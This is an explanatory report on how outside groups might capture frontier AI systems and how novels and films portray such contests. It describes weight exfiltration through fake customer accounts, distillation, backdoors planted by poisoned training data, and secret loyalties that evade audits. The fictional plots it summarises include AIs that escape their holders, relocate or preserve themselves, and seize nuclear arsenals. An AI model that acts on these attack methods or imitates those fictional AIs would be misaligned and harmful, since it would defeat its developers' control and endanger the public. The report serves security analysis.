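# Outside groups seeking control of a capable AI system, in fiction and in security analysis

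## What there is to seize, who might want it and how it could be taken

The AI systems that answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer are very large statistical models. A developer trains one by running huge quantities of text and other data through thousands of specialised chips and adjusting billions of numbers until the model performs well. Frontier models are the most capable models of their day, and only a few companies build them. In this report, capture means gaining possession of an AI system, or the ability to use or direct it, against the will of whoever holds it. An outside group is anyone other than the developer who attempts this, including the government of the developer's own country.

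### The parts of an AI system

Security analysts have worried most about the model weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what a model can do. The weights of a frontier model already filled terabytes when RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation, studied how to protect them. RAND focused on the weights because they combine nearly everything expensive about the system in one object. Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and a thief with the finished weights avoids that cost. The thief still needs the architecture, meaning the layout of the network into which the numbers fit, though RAND thought it might be possible to work this out from the weights. The thief also needs computers to run the model, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word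 or a piece of one). These are 2024 prices. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the development cost of closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, at hundreds of millions of dollars. Nobody gains by guarding a particular copy of an open-weight model, because its developer has published the weights for anyone to download.

Algorithmic secrets are the unpublished knowledge of how to train or run a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), finds them scattered through code, documents, messages and researchers' heads, and some are short enough to pass on at a party. They are very valuable. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power that language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance. A thief who steals weights has one working model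 at once, while stolen methods help the thief build one model after another. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of answers to steer a model. Anyone who had stolen it before publication would have gained no model, only a way to make every model they built later more usable. A thief without chips, data and engineers could do little with such a method except sell it.

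Computers are therefore worth seizing too. Liang Wenfeng, who runs the Chinese developer DeepSeek, told his investors that he needed 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips to train a frontier model but that Huawei could supply only 16,000, according to leaked remarks in Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*. An outsider can also use chips remotely. The same newsletter reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, claimed another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia chips smuggled into China or accessed remotely in Thailand.

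Accounts and credentials are less ambitious targets. A customer's account lets intruders query the model, and an employee's password may help them get to the weights through the internal network.

The last thing to seize is the authority to decide who may use the system, what it must refuse, what goes into its next round of training and whether it runs at all. Company executives hold most of this authority. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, point out that senior leaders can often override security controls and explain away unusual access as business need.

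### Six ways to capture it or deny it to its holder

The most direct way to take a model is to copy its weights. Security engineers use "exfiltration" to mean moving data out of the holder's systems without permission. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) analyzes a case in which an intruder has already broken into a server that answers customers' questions. The intruder has no physical access to the server, so the weights have to leave over the network, slowly enough that nobody notices the traffic. The intruder opens fake customer accounts and sends the data out inside the server's responses to them.

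A rival can also imitate the system from its answers, without taking the file. This is called distillation, and it means training one model, the "student", on the answers of another, the "teacher", so that the student acquires some of the teacher's abilities. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, but distilling someone else's is disputed. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's Claude models. This is only Anthropic's account, and none of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the story. Fortune (2026) raised the question of where standard industry practice begins. It is also hard to tell how much a student owes to its teacher, as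 Transformer acknowledges in the case of Kimi. Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, told a committee of the US Congress that the teacher's safeguards do not transfer with its abilities. He runs an association that the large American developers support, so he too speaks for an interested party.

Some outsiders want only the system's answers, which they can get by using it without permission. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, but commercial proxy services resell it through networks of false accounts, and their customers can use Claude for as long as an account lasts. Anthropic describes one network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced each one the company closed.

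An outside group could secretly alter a system so that it serves them while its owner still runs it. One way is to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a chosen signal sets off. Banerjee and Aarne imagine Chinese intelligence officers putting poisoned examples in public code used to train an American coding model. The model works normally until it detects American software, perhaps from a federal contractor's naming style, and then adds security holes that look like ordinary mistakes. A secret loyalty is a broader hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group, and it may not need a signal. Banerjee and Aarne think current models lack the awareness and agency for a full secret loyalty. But researchers have built test models with narrow ones, and in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), auditors who could only question the models detected few of them.

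An outside group that takes legal or organisational command of an AI system doesn't need to break in. In June 2026 the Trump administration restricted access to two models, Mythos and Fable 5, according to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI Models Escaped and Hacked a Company in Cybersecurity Test Gone Wrong*. Such an order can take effect without anyone moving the model's files. A bill before Congress, the Frontier Act, would go further and let the government suspend a model's development or deployment if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A hostile buyer or a faction on the board could in principle gain the power to direct the system as well as block its use.

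Finally, an outsider who cannot take the system, or does not want it, can destroy or disable it. One simple way is to flood a data centre with traffic until it stops working. A slower method, which Banerjee and Aarne call model sabotage, is to corrupt training so that the next model comes out worse. They doubt that anyone would spend heavily on this today, since AI is not yet central to building weapons, but they expect that to change. As a precedent, they cite Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme.

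An older scheme in information security sorts such harms into breaches of confidentiality (someone reads what they should not), integrity (someone tampers) and availability (the system goes down). Copying, backdoors and flooding fit these categories well, but legal command fits badly because the scheme depends on everyone agreeing who the rightful holder is, and the parties to a struggle over command disagree about that.

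### Copying and exclusive possession

Someone who steals model weights by copying them leaves the originals in place, so the owner may well not know about the theft.

| Way | What the outside group gains | What the holder still has |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the weights | A working model, permanently | The same model, no longer alone |
| Imitate from answers | A partial likeness in a model of its own | The model, with less of a lead |
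| Use without permission | Answers, until the account closes | The model, and the power to cut off access |
| Alter secretly | Hidden influence over what the model does | A model that the holder wrongly trusts |
| Take command | Direction of the system, or a veto over it | Perhaps the files and the staff, without the final say |
| Destroy or disable | A rival's loss | Any backups and know-how that survive |

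The holder loses the system only if an attacker takes command of it or destroys it. The owner of a copied model keeps the original but cannot undo the theft, because the thief can duplicate the file again in an afternoon. RAND describes one known leak of a leading model, and arguably a second, as irreversible. The owner loses a lead over competitors and has no say in how the copy behaves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that thieves could strip out a model's safeguards and would face none of the reputational, legal or commercial pressures that restrain a legitimate developer.

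Gaining exclusive possession is much harder than copying the weights. An attacker must take or wipe every copy, including the backups, and then deal with the people who know how to build another. RAND includes armed break-in and military takeover among its 38 routes to the weights, but it treats them as ways to get the file, and its analysis of states mostly assumes a foreign intelligence service that copies in secret. Fiction differs from security analysis here, because storytellers have good reason to prefer a single machine that one side can hold, lose and recapture. That picture does fit some of what an attacker might seize, since a chip can be in only one building and only one person at a time can have the final say over what a system does.

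### Who would want it

Criminals want money. Meserole told Congress that fairly unskilled criminals already develop and sell ransomware written with AI, and a model without safeguards would serve them better than the public version. Banerjee and Aarne do not expect criminals to bother with backdoors, since stealing weights or ordinary data pays more for less effort. They allow one exception in theory, in which a fraudster buys certain shares and then biases a model that investment funds rely on so that it favours those shares.

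A rival firm wants the capability sooner and more cheaply than if it developed the system alone. It is also the thief best placed to profit from algorithmic secrets, because it already has chips and engineers.

Foreign states have the widest range of motives. Banerjee and Aarne list stealing intellectual property, gaining a battlefield advantage, holding back American AI and sabotaging infrastructure, and they judge states the likeliest group to tamper with a model. The main restraint on states is the diplomatic damage of getting caught. States also have the most to spend, and RAND puts the best-resourced of them in the highest of its five grades of attacker. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US intelligence community's 2024 threat assessment already identified AI as a priority target for foreign services. Nearly all of this literature is American,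 and the foreign state it discusses is usually China. A developer in Beijing would list different states, and with some reason, since RAND itself cites a press report that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011.

The developer's own government is its protector but may also want control of its system. Gekker and colleagues note that frontier systems belong mostly to private companies, and that the US government made protecting them official policy in October 2024 without saying how it would respond to an attack on them. A government may want a system for its armed forces or spies, or may want to keep it from other countries or stop it altogether. None of this counts as capture if the company agrees. RAND warns that its assessments understate the difficulty for companies in countries whose intelligence services have a history of operating domestically.

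Activists get the least attention. Banerjee and Aarne's list of attackers includes terrorist organisations, which they expect to manage little beyond crude poisoning of public data, and even AI agents with their own goals, which are not outside groups in the sense used here. The list has no separate entry for activists. One activist might want to copy and publish the weights so that no company controls them, and another might want to destroy a system that seems too dangerous to exist.

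### How insiders serve them

An insider is an employee or contractor who misuses legitimate access, alone or for an outside group, and every group above could use one. RAND's list of ways to gain an insider includes bribery, extortion and getting one's own candidate hired. A criminal gang could use bribery or extortion, and a foreign intelligence service could use all three. A rival firm may need only a researcher who remembers useful information. An activist may already work for the developer, since Banerjee and Aarne list ideological conviction among insiders' motives, along with foreign recruitment and personal grievance.

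Insiders are useful because they can get past obstacles that slow an intruder down. Someone in the building can carry weights out on a drive. Someone on the training staff can reach the private data used in the later stages of training, study the filters that screen it, and write poisoned examples to pass them. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated the human routes to algorithmic secrets as highly feasible for attackers at every level, including amateurs. Some employees reveal secrets in conversation without meaning to. Junior engineers handle the training data and the weights directly, while executives can overrule people who would object. An executive could also act without an outside group, by giving a model a secret loyalty to himself.

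US law is clearer about some insiders than others. The Economic Espionage Act plainly covers an employee who works for a foreign government. Prosecutors would probably charge other insiders under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but Banerjee and Aarne know of no case that has tested it on an employee who corrupts a model using access the company granted.

### The kinds of evidence

Novels and films can show which captures people have found easy to imagine, and research on audiences and policymakers can examine whether the stories changed what anyone believed or did. Written scenarios explore how one decision might lead to the next, as do tabletop exercises, in which people play governments or companies in an invented crisis. Formal models show what follows if rivals behave as the equations assume. Expert judgement is the best source on what a given attacker could manage today, while a laboratory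 test is the best way to find out whether a particular method of copying or altering a model works at all. Only case reports can establish what has happened, and they cover only what somebody noticed and made public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no known case, as of December 2025, of a confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights, apart from leaks. This is weak reassurance, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-grade state attacks they knew of had never become public.

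## How novels, films and series portray the contest

Writers wrote about fights over AI systems decades before any company had model weights worth stealing. In William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984), an AI hires thieves to free it. *Ghost in the Shell*, *Person of Interest*, *Devs*, *Pantheon* and the two latest *Mission: Impossible* films followed between 1995 and 2025. Each of the six stories shows what the asset is, who wants it, how they try to take it, what decides the outcome, and what the AI wants. Security analysts spend most of their effort on the first three points and rarely ask what the AI wants.

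### The six plots

In *Neuromancer*, the contested system is a pair of AIs, Wintermute and Neuromancer, owned by the Tessier-Ashpools, a rich family with a villa in orbit. The family planned them as halves of one greater mind and gave Wintermute a built-in need to merge with the other half. The merger is illegal, and a police force called the Turing Registry enforces the ban. Wintermute therefore recruits criminals through a broken ex-soldier whose personality it has rebuilt. He cures the hacker Case of nerve damage, then poisons him to keep him obedient. Turing agents arrest Case, but Wintermute kills them using the space habitat's machines. Case's crew breaks through Neuromancer's defences with a Chinese military virus and pressures the one family member awake in the villa into speaking a password. The halves then unite into a mind that nobody owns.

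In Mamoru Oshii's animated film *Ghost in the Shell*, two agencies of the same government fight over an AI. Section 6, which has the foreign minister's backing, secretly built it for political operations. The public knows it as the Puppet Master, a hacker who breaks into people's computerised brains. After becoming conscious, the AI cannot leave Section 6's network as software, so it hacks a factory to build a cyborg body and escapes in that. A truck hits the body, which ends up with Section 9, a public-security unit, where the AI asks for political asylum. Section 6's chief arrives with a permit to reclaim the body, and a camouflaged agent who came with him steals it before anyone rules on the request. Major Kusanagi of Section 9 goes after it, and she and the AI merge their minds as Section 6's snipers close in to destroy them both.

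In the television series *Person of Interest* (CBS, 2011–2016), a reclusive programmer named Harold Finch has built the Machine, which searches surveillance data for the US government and predicts terrorist attacks. Decima Technologies, a private intelligence company, wants access to the Machine, and a hacker who calls herself Root wants to set it free. The officials in charge of the programme kill people to keep it secret. In the third season Decima acquires a rival system, Samaritan, and needs the government's surveillance feeds to run it. According to the fan-written Person of Interest Wiki, Decima's head, John Greer, tells a senator that in return for the feeds, the government can deny involvement and Decima will take the blame if there is a civil liberties scandal. A violent privacy movement called Vigilance puts officials on trial for the surveillance. Greer then reveals that he created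 Vigilance to frighten the government into accepting his offer.

Alex Garland's *Devs* (2020) fits the definition of AI only loosely, since the system at stake is a quantum computer that reconstructs the past and projects the future. It belongs here because its theft is the most ordinary of the six. Sergei, a Russian spy working as an engineer at a company called Amaya, gets a transfer to the secret team that runs the computer, and on his first day he records its code with his wristwatch. Forest, the chief executive, has his head of security suffocate Sergei that night and fake a suicide. The Russians then try to recruit Sergei's girlfriend Lily in his place, and a US senator wants the technology for her government.

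In *Pantheon*, an animated series of 2022 and 2023 based on stories by Ken Liu, the AI systems that groups compete to control are uploaded human minds. Two technology firms, Logorhythms in the United States and Alliance Telecom in India, scan human brains, destroying them in the process, and run the minds as software, wiping their memories so that they keep working. Vinod Chanda, an Alliance engineer whose boss kidnaps and uploads him, escapes and sends the plans for uploading to institutes around the world. He hopes for company, but the plans start an arms race in which the United States, China, Russia, Britain, Israel and Iran all acquire uploaded agents. Every upload slowly decays because of a flaw, so whoever holds a cure has leverage over all of them.

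In *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023) and its sequel, *The Final Reckoning* (2025), governments want to control the Entity, an AI that has spread through the world's networks and can falsify digital records. Its original source code is in a locked compartment on a Russian submarine, which the Entity sank by tricking the crew. Several states, an arms broker and Gabriel, the Entity's human agent, chase the two halves of the key. The American agent Ethan Hunt is after them too, but he wants to destroy the Entity. In the second film, it takes over one nuclear arsenal after another until Hunt's team lures it into a vault in South Africa and traps it on a single drive.

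| Work | The asset | Who wants it | How they try | What decides the outcome | What the AI wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Neuromancer* | Two linked AIs owned by a family firm | Wintermute wants its other half; the Turing police want to stop it | Hired thieves, a military virus, a coerced heir | The heir speaks the password | To merge |
| *Ghost in the Shell* | An AI in a cyborg body | Section 6, its maker; Section 9 has it briefly | A minister's permit, then theft, then snipers | The AI merges with Kusanagi | Asylum, offspring and mortality |
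| *Person of Interest* | The Machine, later also Samaritan | Decima, Root, the US government; Vigilance fights the surveillance | A virus, a race to a telephone, a raid; later a political bargain | In season two, the Machine has already moved | To protect itself and to go on saving people |
| *Devs* | A computer that shows past and future | Russian intelligence, a US senator | An employee copies code | The company kills the spy; later a colleague sabotages the project | Nothing |
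| *Pantheon* | Uploaded minds and the cure for their decay | Two firms, then six states | Kidnapping, extortion, attacks on servers | Uploads escape, and leaks end every monopoly | Each mind wants something different |
| *Mission: Impossible* | The Entity's source code | Rival states, Gabriel, Hunt | A race for a key, then a dive to a wreck | Hunt's team traps the Entity on a drive | To survive |

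### The call that unlocks the Machine

The last two episodes of *Person of Interest*'s second season, "Zero Day" and "God Mode", put almost every kind of contender into one plot, whose mechanics are unusually exact for television.

The attack begins months earlier. Kara Stanton, a former CIA officer working for Decima, straps bombs to John Reese, Finch's partner, and to a serving CIA agent. She forces the two men to steal a hard drive and install the virus it contains, which targets the Machine through the Department of Defense. The Machine normally sends Finch the Social Security numbers of people about to commit or suffer a violent crime, cases that the government considers irrelevant. As the virus gradually takes effect, the Machine first sends no numbers for three days. Later it sends them too late to help, and a poisoned doctor dies. Then it starts to shut down its main functions.

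After ten more days of silence, the Machine produces one number, for a technology millionaire named Ernest Thornhill. By then, the virus is less than 24 hours from going live, according to TV Tropes' *Recap / Person of Interest S02 E21*. Thornhill has been buying up New York's payphone companies, but nobody has met him because the Machine invented him. It has been using his identity and a real company to prepare for what comes next.

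In *Person of Interest*, Finch built an emergency procedure into the Machine. Root explains that when the virus's countdown ends, the Machine will enter a debugging mode, telephone a payphone in New York and give full administrative access to whoever answers. Root wants to keep Decima from answering, and she makes Finch help her by threatening to kill Grace, his fiancée, who believes he is dead. Doux Reviews' *Person of Interest Zero Day* (2013) calls Finch's design "a stupid plan" and notes that the access lasts 24 hours, a separate period from the virus's countdown.

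It is hard to disagree, since the procedure checks only that somebody is at the right telephone, not who it is. But Finch had a good reason for including it. An administrator locked out by an attacker needs some way back in, though an attacker who knows about it can use it too. Decima can get around the Machine's ordinary defences by causing an emergency and then getting to the payphone, much as a thief takes over an email account by resetting its password.

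In *Person of Interest*, Root answers a payphone call that gives her full access to the Machine, an AI system. Finch, who knows which payphone will ring, has rewired the line so that Reese can take the same call at another one nearby. Reese gets full access too, and neither can shut the other out. The Machine tells Reese where Decima's gunmen are by the hours of a clock face, and he shoots them one after another. Root asks it for tones instead of words and fires through a door at men she cannot see.

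Full access as administrator does not give Reese command of the Machine. Everyone races to the Hanford nuclear site in Washington State, where the government houses it, but Reese arrives late because the Machine keeps sending him to rescue strangers on the way. When Root reaches the hall, the hardware is gone. She is about to shoot Finch when Sameen Shaw, a former government assassin who has come with Reese, shoots Root.

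Finch then explains that he had hidden code in the Machine that would free it to protect itself if anyone endangered it, and that Decima's virus set that code off. Under the definitions used earlier, the code is a backdoor that the developer planted against his own customer and an outside attacker unknowingly triggered. The Machine had arranged its own move to a place that neither Finch nor the government knows.

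The official in charge of the programme enters next with government gunmen. He offers Finch complete independence in return for finding the Machine or building another. Finch refuses, because the government had made the same offer to his friend and business partner Nathan Ingram and then killed him. Finch's group walks out. An unseen superior then telephones the official's own assassin and has everyone left in the room shot, including the official.

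In *Person of Interest*, Decima spends a season trying to seize the Machine but ends up controlling nothing, and the government loses the hardware. The Machine soon calls Finch and Reese on a payphone and sends the government a new number, but it now decides who receives the numbers.

### Methods the stories use and one they leave out

These plots cover most of the ways to capture an AI system. In *Devs*, Sergei, an insider working for a foreign state, copies code. In *Ghost in the Shell*, Section 6 has legal command of the AI through a minister's permit, but resorts to theft when another agency gets in the way. In *Person of Interest*, Decima alters the Machine with a virus. Finch's allies later alter Samaritan more discreetly, by stealing seven of its servers and planting code in them that makes Samaritan overlook seven people.

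Some stories also show governments fighting over people for what they know. *Ghost in the Shell* opens with Kusanagi assassinating a foreign diplomat to stop a programmer named Daita from defecting and taking his knowledge out of the country. Section 9 learns only later that Daita had worked on the secret AI project. In *Pantheon*, Logorhythms has raised a teenager named Caspian from birth to repair the flaw in uploaded minds. Israeli agents kidnap him because he can produce the cure, which their state needs to keep its own uploaded agent running.

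None of the six stories uses distillation, in which a thief copies a system by asking it many questions and training another model on the answers. It would be hard to dramatize because the questions are dull and the owner still has the original system afterwards.

The contenders also differ from those in the security literature. Analysts write mostly about a foreign state, usually China. American officials are contenders in four of the six stories, and in *Ghost in the Shell* a government agency built the system. Foreign intelligence services also appear. In *Person of Interest*, China has spies in a technology company, and in *Devs*, the homeless man outside Lily's flat is a Russian agent who had been supervising Sergei. But when a character has to choose, the person making an offer or threatening violence is usually from the home government.

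Criminals in these stories mostly work for someone else, whereas analysts expect them to steal for profit. In *Neuromancer*, Case takes the job in exchange for a cure and learns only afterwards that his employer has poisoned him to make sure he finishes it. Activists barely appear in the analysts' lists of attackers, but *Person of Interest* features a whole activist movement, Vigilance, although it is partly a fraud. Greer's use of Vigilance suggests that one outside group might create another to frighten the holder into a deal, a possibility missing from those lists.

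### A single copy, a key and a building

Software theft is hard to dramatize because the owner still has the file after it is stolen, and nobody can see it move. Writers repeatedly use three devices to solve this problem, and each makes the story less accurate about how AI systems work.

The most useful plot device is an AI that exists in only one copy. Whoever takes it deprives the other side of it, and a second theft can reverse the first. In *Ghost in the Shell*, the AI has a reason not to copy itself. The Puppet Master tells Kusanagi that one virus could wipe out a whole set of identical copies, and that it wants offspring that differ from it. *Person of Interest* treats the Machine as one thing in one place for years, until the final episode, when a virus is killing both AIs. TV Tropes describes the Machine and Samaritan each trying to store a backup somewhere safe, and the heroes have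 to save the Machine's copy and stop Samaritan's.

*Pantheon* mostly does not use the device, and its plot is the closest of the six to the economics of copying. Maddie, a teenage programmer, forces Logorhythms to hand over the uploaded mind of her father, David, by shutting down the company's systems at a cost of millions of dollars a second, and the family leaves with him. Several episodes later, after David has died fighting Chanda, the head of Logorhythms reveals that the company has another copy. Maddie had obtained one copy of the file but had no way to make the company give up its own.

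The first murder in *Devs* is meant to keep a stolen secret from reaching Moscow. Forest could not recover the secret once it got there, so he has the man carrying it killed on the night of the theft.

A physical key gives the audience something to watch. Characters can hold it up, steal it, forge it or lose it. It also puts characters who know nothing about computers on equal terms with those who do. Splitting the key in two, as *Dead Reckoning* does, forces enemies to meet, because each needs what the other has. *Neuromancer* uses a spoken password for much the same purpose. The lock needs a living member of the family at the terminal, so software can't open it just by guessing or stealing the password. Molly, the fighter on Case's crew, has to go through the villa to reach the family member.

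Real systems also have keys, in the form of employees' credentials, but replacing a stolen one is routine. The films rule this out by placing the lock at the bottom of the Bering Sea. They take a larger liberty by letting the Entity's original code control its descendants. A thief who obtained the early code of a real system would have an early version of that system, but no control over later copies already running on other people's computers. The films need the original to have this power because otherwise the Entity would be everywhere and the characters would have nothing to chase.

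Some stories also include a place to storm, such as the orbiting villa in *Neuromancer*, Hanford in *Person of Interest*, the shielded bunker in *Devs*, and the Logorhythms site in Norway in *Pantheon*. The location brings together characters who have been working far apart, and it puts them in physical danger in a story about data. In *Ghost in the Shell*, a robotic tank is stationed in an abandoned building, so Kusanagi must fight before she can talk. Real servers also need a physical location, and *Pantheon* makes good use of this when Logorhythms finds and destroys the servers that run David, and later when Chanda fires a missile at those of Laurie Lowell, the first person the company successfully uploaded.

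The Hanford storyline in *Person of Interest* is the cleverest version of the contest, because the characters reach the guarded site where the Machine is supposed to be and find it empty. For two episodes, the audience, the government and Root have all believed that a single machine was kept there.

### When the AI chooses its holder

In five of the six stories, the AI takes part in the struggle over who controls it. This is more useful to a plot than the other devices, because a weak party can win if the AI prefers it, and the best-armed side can capture the building and still lose. The writer also doesn't have to settle who ought to own such a system, since the AI decides.

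Gibson's Wintermute recruits its own contenders, so the people who think they are raiding the Tessier-Ashpools are doing what an AI the family owns wants. Wintermute holds limited Swiss citizenship, but the family firm owns its software and mainframe. The law therefore recognises it as a party with interests of its own while leaving it as somebody's property. The Puppet Master is in the same position when it asks for asylum. Its request makes sense only if Section 6 is a state mistreating a person; if Section 6 is the owner of lost equipment, the permit settles the matter.

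The Machine makes a gentler choice. After freeing itself, it keeps sending terrorism cases to the government and the other cases to Finch. It also telephones Root, who is by then in a psychiatric hospital, and asks whether she can hear it. Root had set out to free the Machine and had nearly shot its maker. Jonathan Nolan, who created the series, said that other people want to manipulate the Machine whereas Root wants to set it free, and the plot rewards her for this.

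In *Person of Interest*, Decima deceives a senator, founds a terrorist movement and kills many people to get control of an AI system called Samaritan. When Samaritan comes online at the close of season three, it asks Decima's leader, Greer, for his commands. He immediately gives up control by asking for its commands instead. Greer believes that such a system should rule, and he wanted to put Samaritan in power, not to possess it.

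The Entity in *Mission: Impossible* picks its human servant, Gabriel, and abandons him when he fails. He spends *The Final Reckoning* trying to become its master. The Entity then turns to Ethan Hunt, its most determined enemy, because he may be able to get it into the vault where it hopes to survive a nuclear war. An AI that chooses who holds it can change its mind, and nobody in the films can make it keep a bargain.

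In *Pantheon*, Julius Pope, who runs Logorhythms, tells Caspian that people will always exploit uploaded minds and that he should pick one he trusts to rule the others. Caspian and Maddie look for a candidate. Joey Coupet, a former astronaut whom the Pentagon uploaded, is suitable but takes the cure and refuses the job. The Israeli upload, Yair, also wants the cure, but Caspian sees his memories, finds him unsuitable and turns him down. Since the uploads were once human, the search looks like recruitment for high office, and it fails for familiar reasons.

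The computer in *Devs* is the only one of these systems without preferences, so the struggle over it stays entirely among people. Stewart, a member of the team, comes closest to ending it. He decides that somebody has to stop the system and crashes the capsule that carries visitors in and out, killing Forest and Lily. The computer survives, and Katie, its chief designer, shows it to the senator and asks for help keeping it switched on, because simulated versions of Forest and Lily now live inside it. The government gains initial access because Katie needs protection for the system, without stealing or seizing anything.

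Model weights on a stolen drive cannot affect who runs them. In the earlier account, the closest thing to a system with a preference about who controls it is a secret loyalty, but a person plants that preference and the system serves whoever planted it. Finch's hidden code is an odd case in between, because a developer planted it to leave the Machine loyal to no holder.

### What a plot can establish

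Stories can show that motives beyond the usual list of money, espionage and military advantage are coherent. Forest guards his computer because it shows him his dead daughter. Maddie attacks a company to get her father back. Greer wants an AI to rule, while Root wants to free one, and neither would respond to the fines or diplomatic consequences that deter a firm or a state. A security planner could reasonably ask whether anyone with access to a system has reasons like these.

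Stories are also good at showing structural weaknesses. The emergency telephone call shows how a recovery procedure can give outsiders access. Decima's bargain with the senator shows how a government could gain the use of a system while a contractor carries the blame. In *Pantheon*, the states hide the decay from their own uploaded agents, and Chanda's leak creates rivals instead of the allies he wanted. An analyst can ask whether a real organisation has any of the same weaknesses. Written scenarios such as *AI 2027* use narrative more directly for that purpose.

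These six plots do not help estimate how often such events happen, and adding more would not help, because writers choose events that hold attention. Gibson has said that he wrote *Neuromancer* in a panic about losing the reader. He has also said that he knew little about how computers worked, and he later credited much of the book's long life to that ignorance. Liu, who had been a software engineer at Microsoft, helped keep *Pantheon* scientifically sound, but even a scientifically plausible mechanism can be rare.

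Writers borrow plot devices from one another, so a device's repetition across works is not evidence that it is realistic. *Neuromancer* set many of the conventions of cyberpunk, including the hacker who enters a visible data space and cuts through its defences, and later writers inherited them. A guarded building or an AI with a favourite human may likewise recur only because it worked in an earlier story. Whether such stories have changed what officials and audiences believe is a separate question that requires its own evidence.

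In all six works somebody notices the attack, and this is the bias most relevant to security. Lily finds a Russian messaging program disguised as a puzzle game on Sergei's phone. The Machine's numbers start arriving late. Developers have most reason to fear a thief who copies a model and leaves no trace, but that theft is the hardest for these stories to portray because it would give the other characters nothing to do.

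## What studies and history show about the influence of such fiction

Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David in 1983, and Joe Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* there in 2023. Each later signed an order on the danger shown in his film, and journalists have partly credited the films. The case that the film influenced the order is much stronger for Reagan, though government papers from the time suggest that *WarGames* had less influence than is popularly claimed.

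### Reagan's question about *WarGames*

In *WarGames*, a teenager searching for unreleased computer games from his home computer accidentally gains unauthorized access to a military AI system at NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America. He logs in with a password that the system's designer left for himself and starts what he thinks is a game of nuclear war, but the computer controls real missiles and plays in earnest.

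Reagan saw *WarGames* on 4 June 1983, according to The War Zone's *The Movie War Games Inspired President Reagan To Take Cybersecurity Seriously*. Four days later he met cabinet members and members of Congress at the White House. MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity* describes him putting down his index cards, finding that nobody else had seen the film, and recounting its plot in detail. He then asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether someone could really break into the government's most sensitive computers. The journalist Fred Kaplan (2016), whose research most retellings rely on, writes that Vessey returned a week later and told him that "the problem is much worse than you think". Memos and studies followed, and on 17 September 1984 Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145),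 on telecommunications and computer security.

The CIA's files contain an early White House draft of the *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security*, with a cover note dated 7 September 1983. According to the note, a member of the National Security Council staff had convened a small group to rewrite a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on 29 August, less than twelve weeks after Reagan's question, and worked from a draft by the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. The CIA official who wrote the note observed that adding computers significantly changed the directive's scope and that the NSA's proposed role was controversial. Neither the draft nor the note mentions the film.

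These papers are consistent with Kaplan's account. The dates fit, and the main addition to the old policy was the subject Reagan had asked about. But the officials already had a directive to revise, and the NSA stood to gain authority from a broader one. Pressure also came from outside the White House. The GAO, which audits the government for Congress, had called for new guidance on protecting sensitive information, and a House subcommittee published a report on computer security five months before Reagan signed the new directive.

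The published text of the resulting directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), lists foreign nations, terrorist groups and criminals as those who could exploit government systems, but not curious teenagers like the one in the film. The directive made the head of the NSA responsible for examining government systems for weaknesses, and it told the government to help private companies protect sensitive information too. Congress later overrode parts of this arrangement. President George H. W. Bush signed a revised version in July 1990, and the National Security Council (1992) released part of it.

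In 1967 Willis Ware, a computer scientist at RAND, warned that putting information online would jeopardise secrecy. According to MIT Technology Review (2016), Kaplan found that Ware later advised the writers of *WarGames*. Specialists had therefore understood the problem for sixteen years before the film prompted a president to ask about it. It's reasonable to believe that his question hastened the new directive and helped bring computers into it, but the government would probably have addressed computer security eventually without the film.

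### Biden and the Entity

The story that *Dead Reckoning* influenced President Biden's executive order on AI comes from one remark. In an article on the order, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, Fortune (2023) quoted Bruce Reed, the White House deputy chief of staff, who had watched the film with him. Reed said that if the president had not already been concerned about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about" after the film. Two days later, another Fortune (2023) article claimed that the film "helped inspire" the order, although Reed had said only that it added to Biden's existing concern.

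Biden had plenty of other sources of information about AI. The Independent reports that in the preceding months he discussed it twice with his council of science advisers, raised it at two cabinet meetings, and questioned technology executives and advocates about what it could do. Executive Order 14110 addressed one kind of capture by requiring developers of the most powerful models to tell the government how they protected their model weights. But nobody in *Dead Reckoning* copies a model's weights, and Reed's remark does not connect the film to any provision. The order would very probably have been the same if Biden had not seen the film.

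### Why an invented event might work like a memory

Political scientists J. Furman Daniel and Paul Musgrave proposed a mechanism for this influence in a 2017 article, which Lawyers, Guns & Money's *How Tom Clancy Novels Shaped American Foreign Policy* (2018) quotes at length. They argue that an absorbed reader builds a mental picture of a story's events, which they call a "synthetic experience", and later draws on it much as on a memory or something learned from a textbook. This contradicts the common assumption that readers discard the invented parts of a story and keep any facts. The picture can even displace factual knowledge, because a well-told story makes an unprecedented event feel natural.

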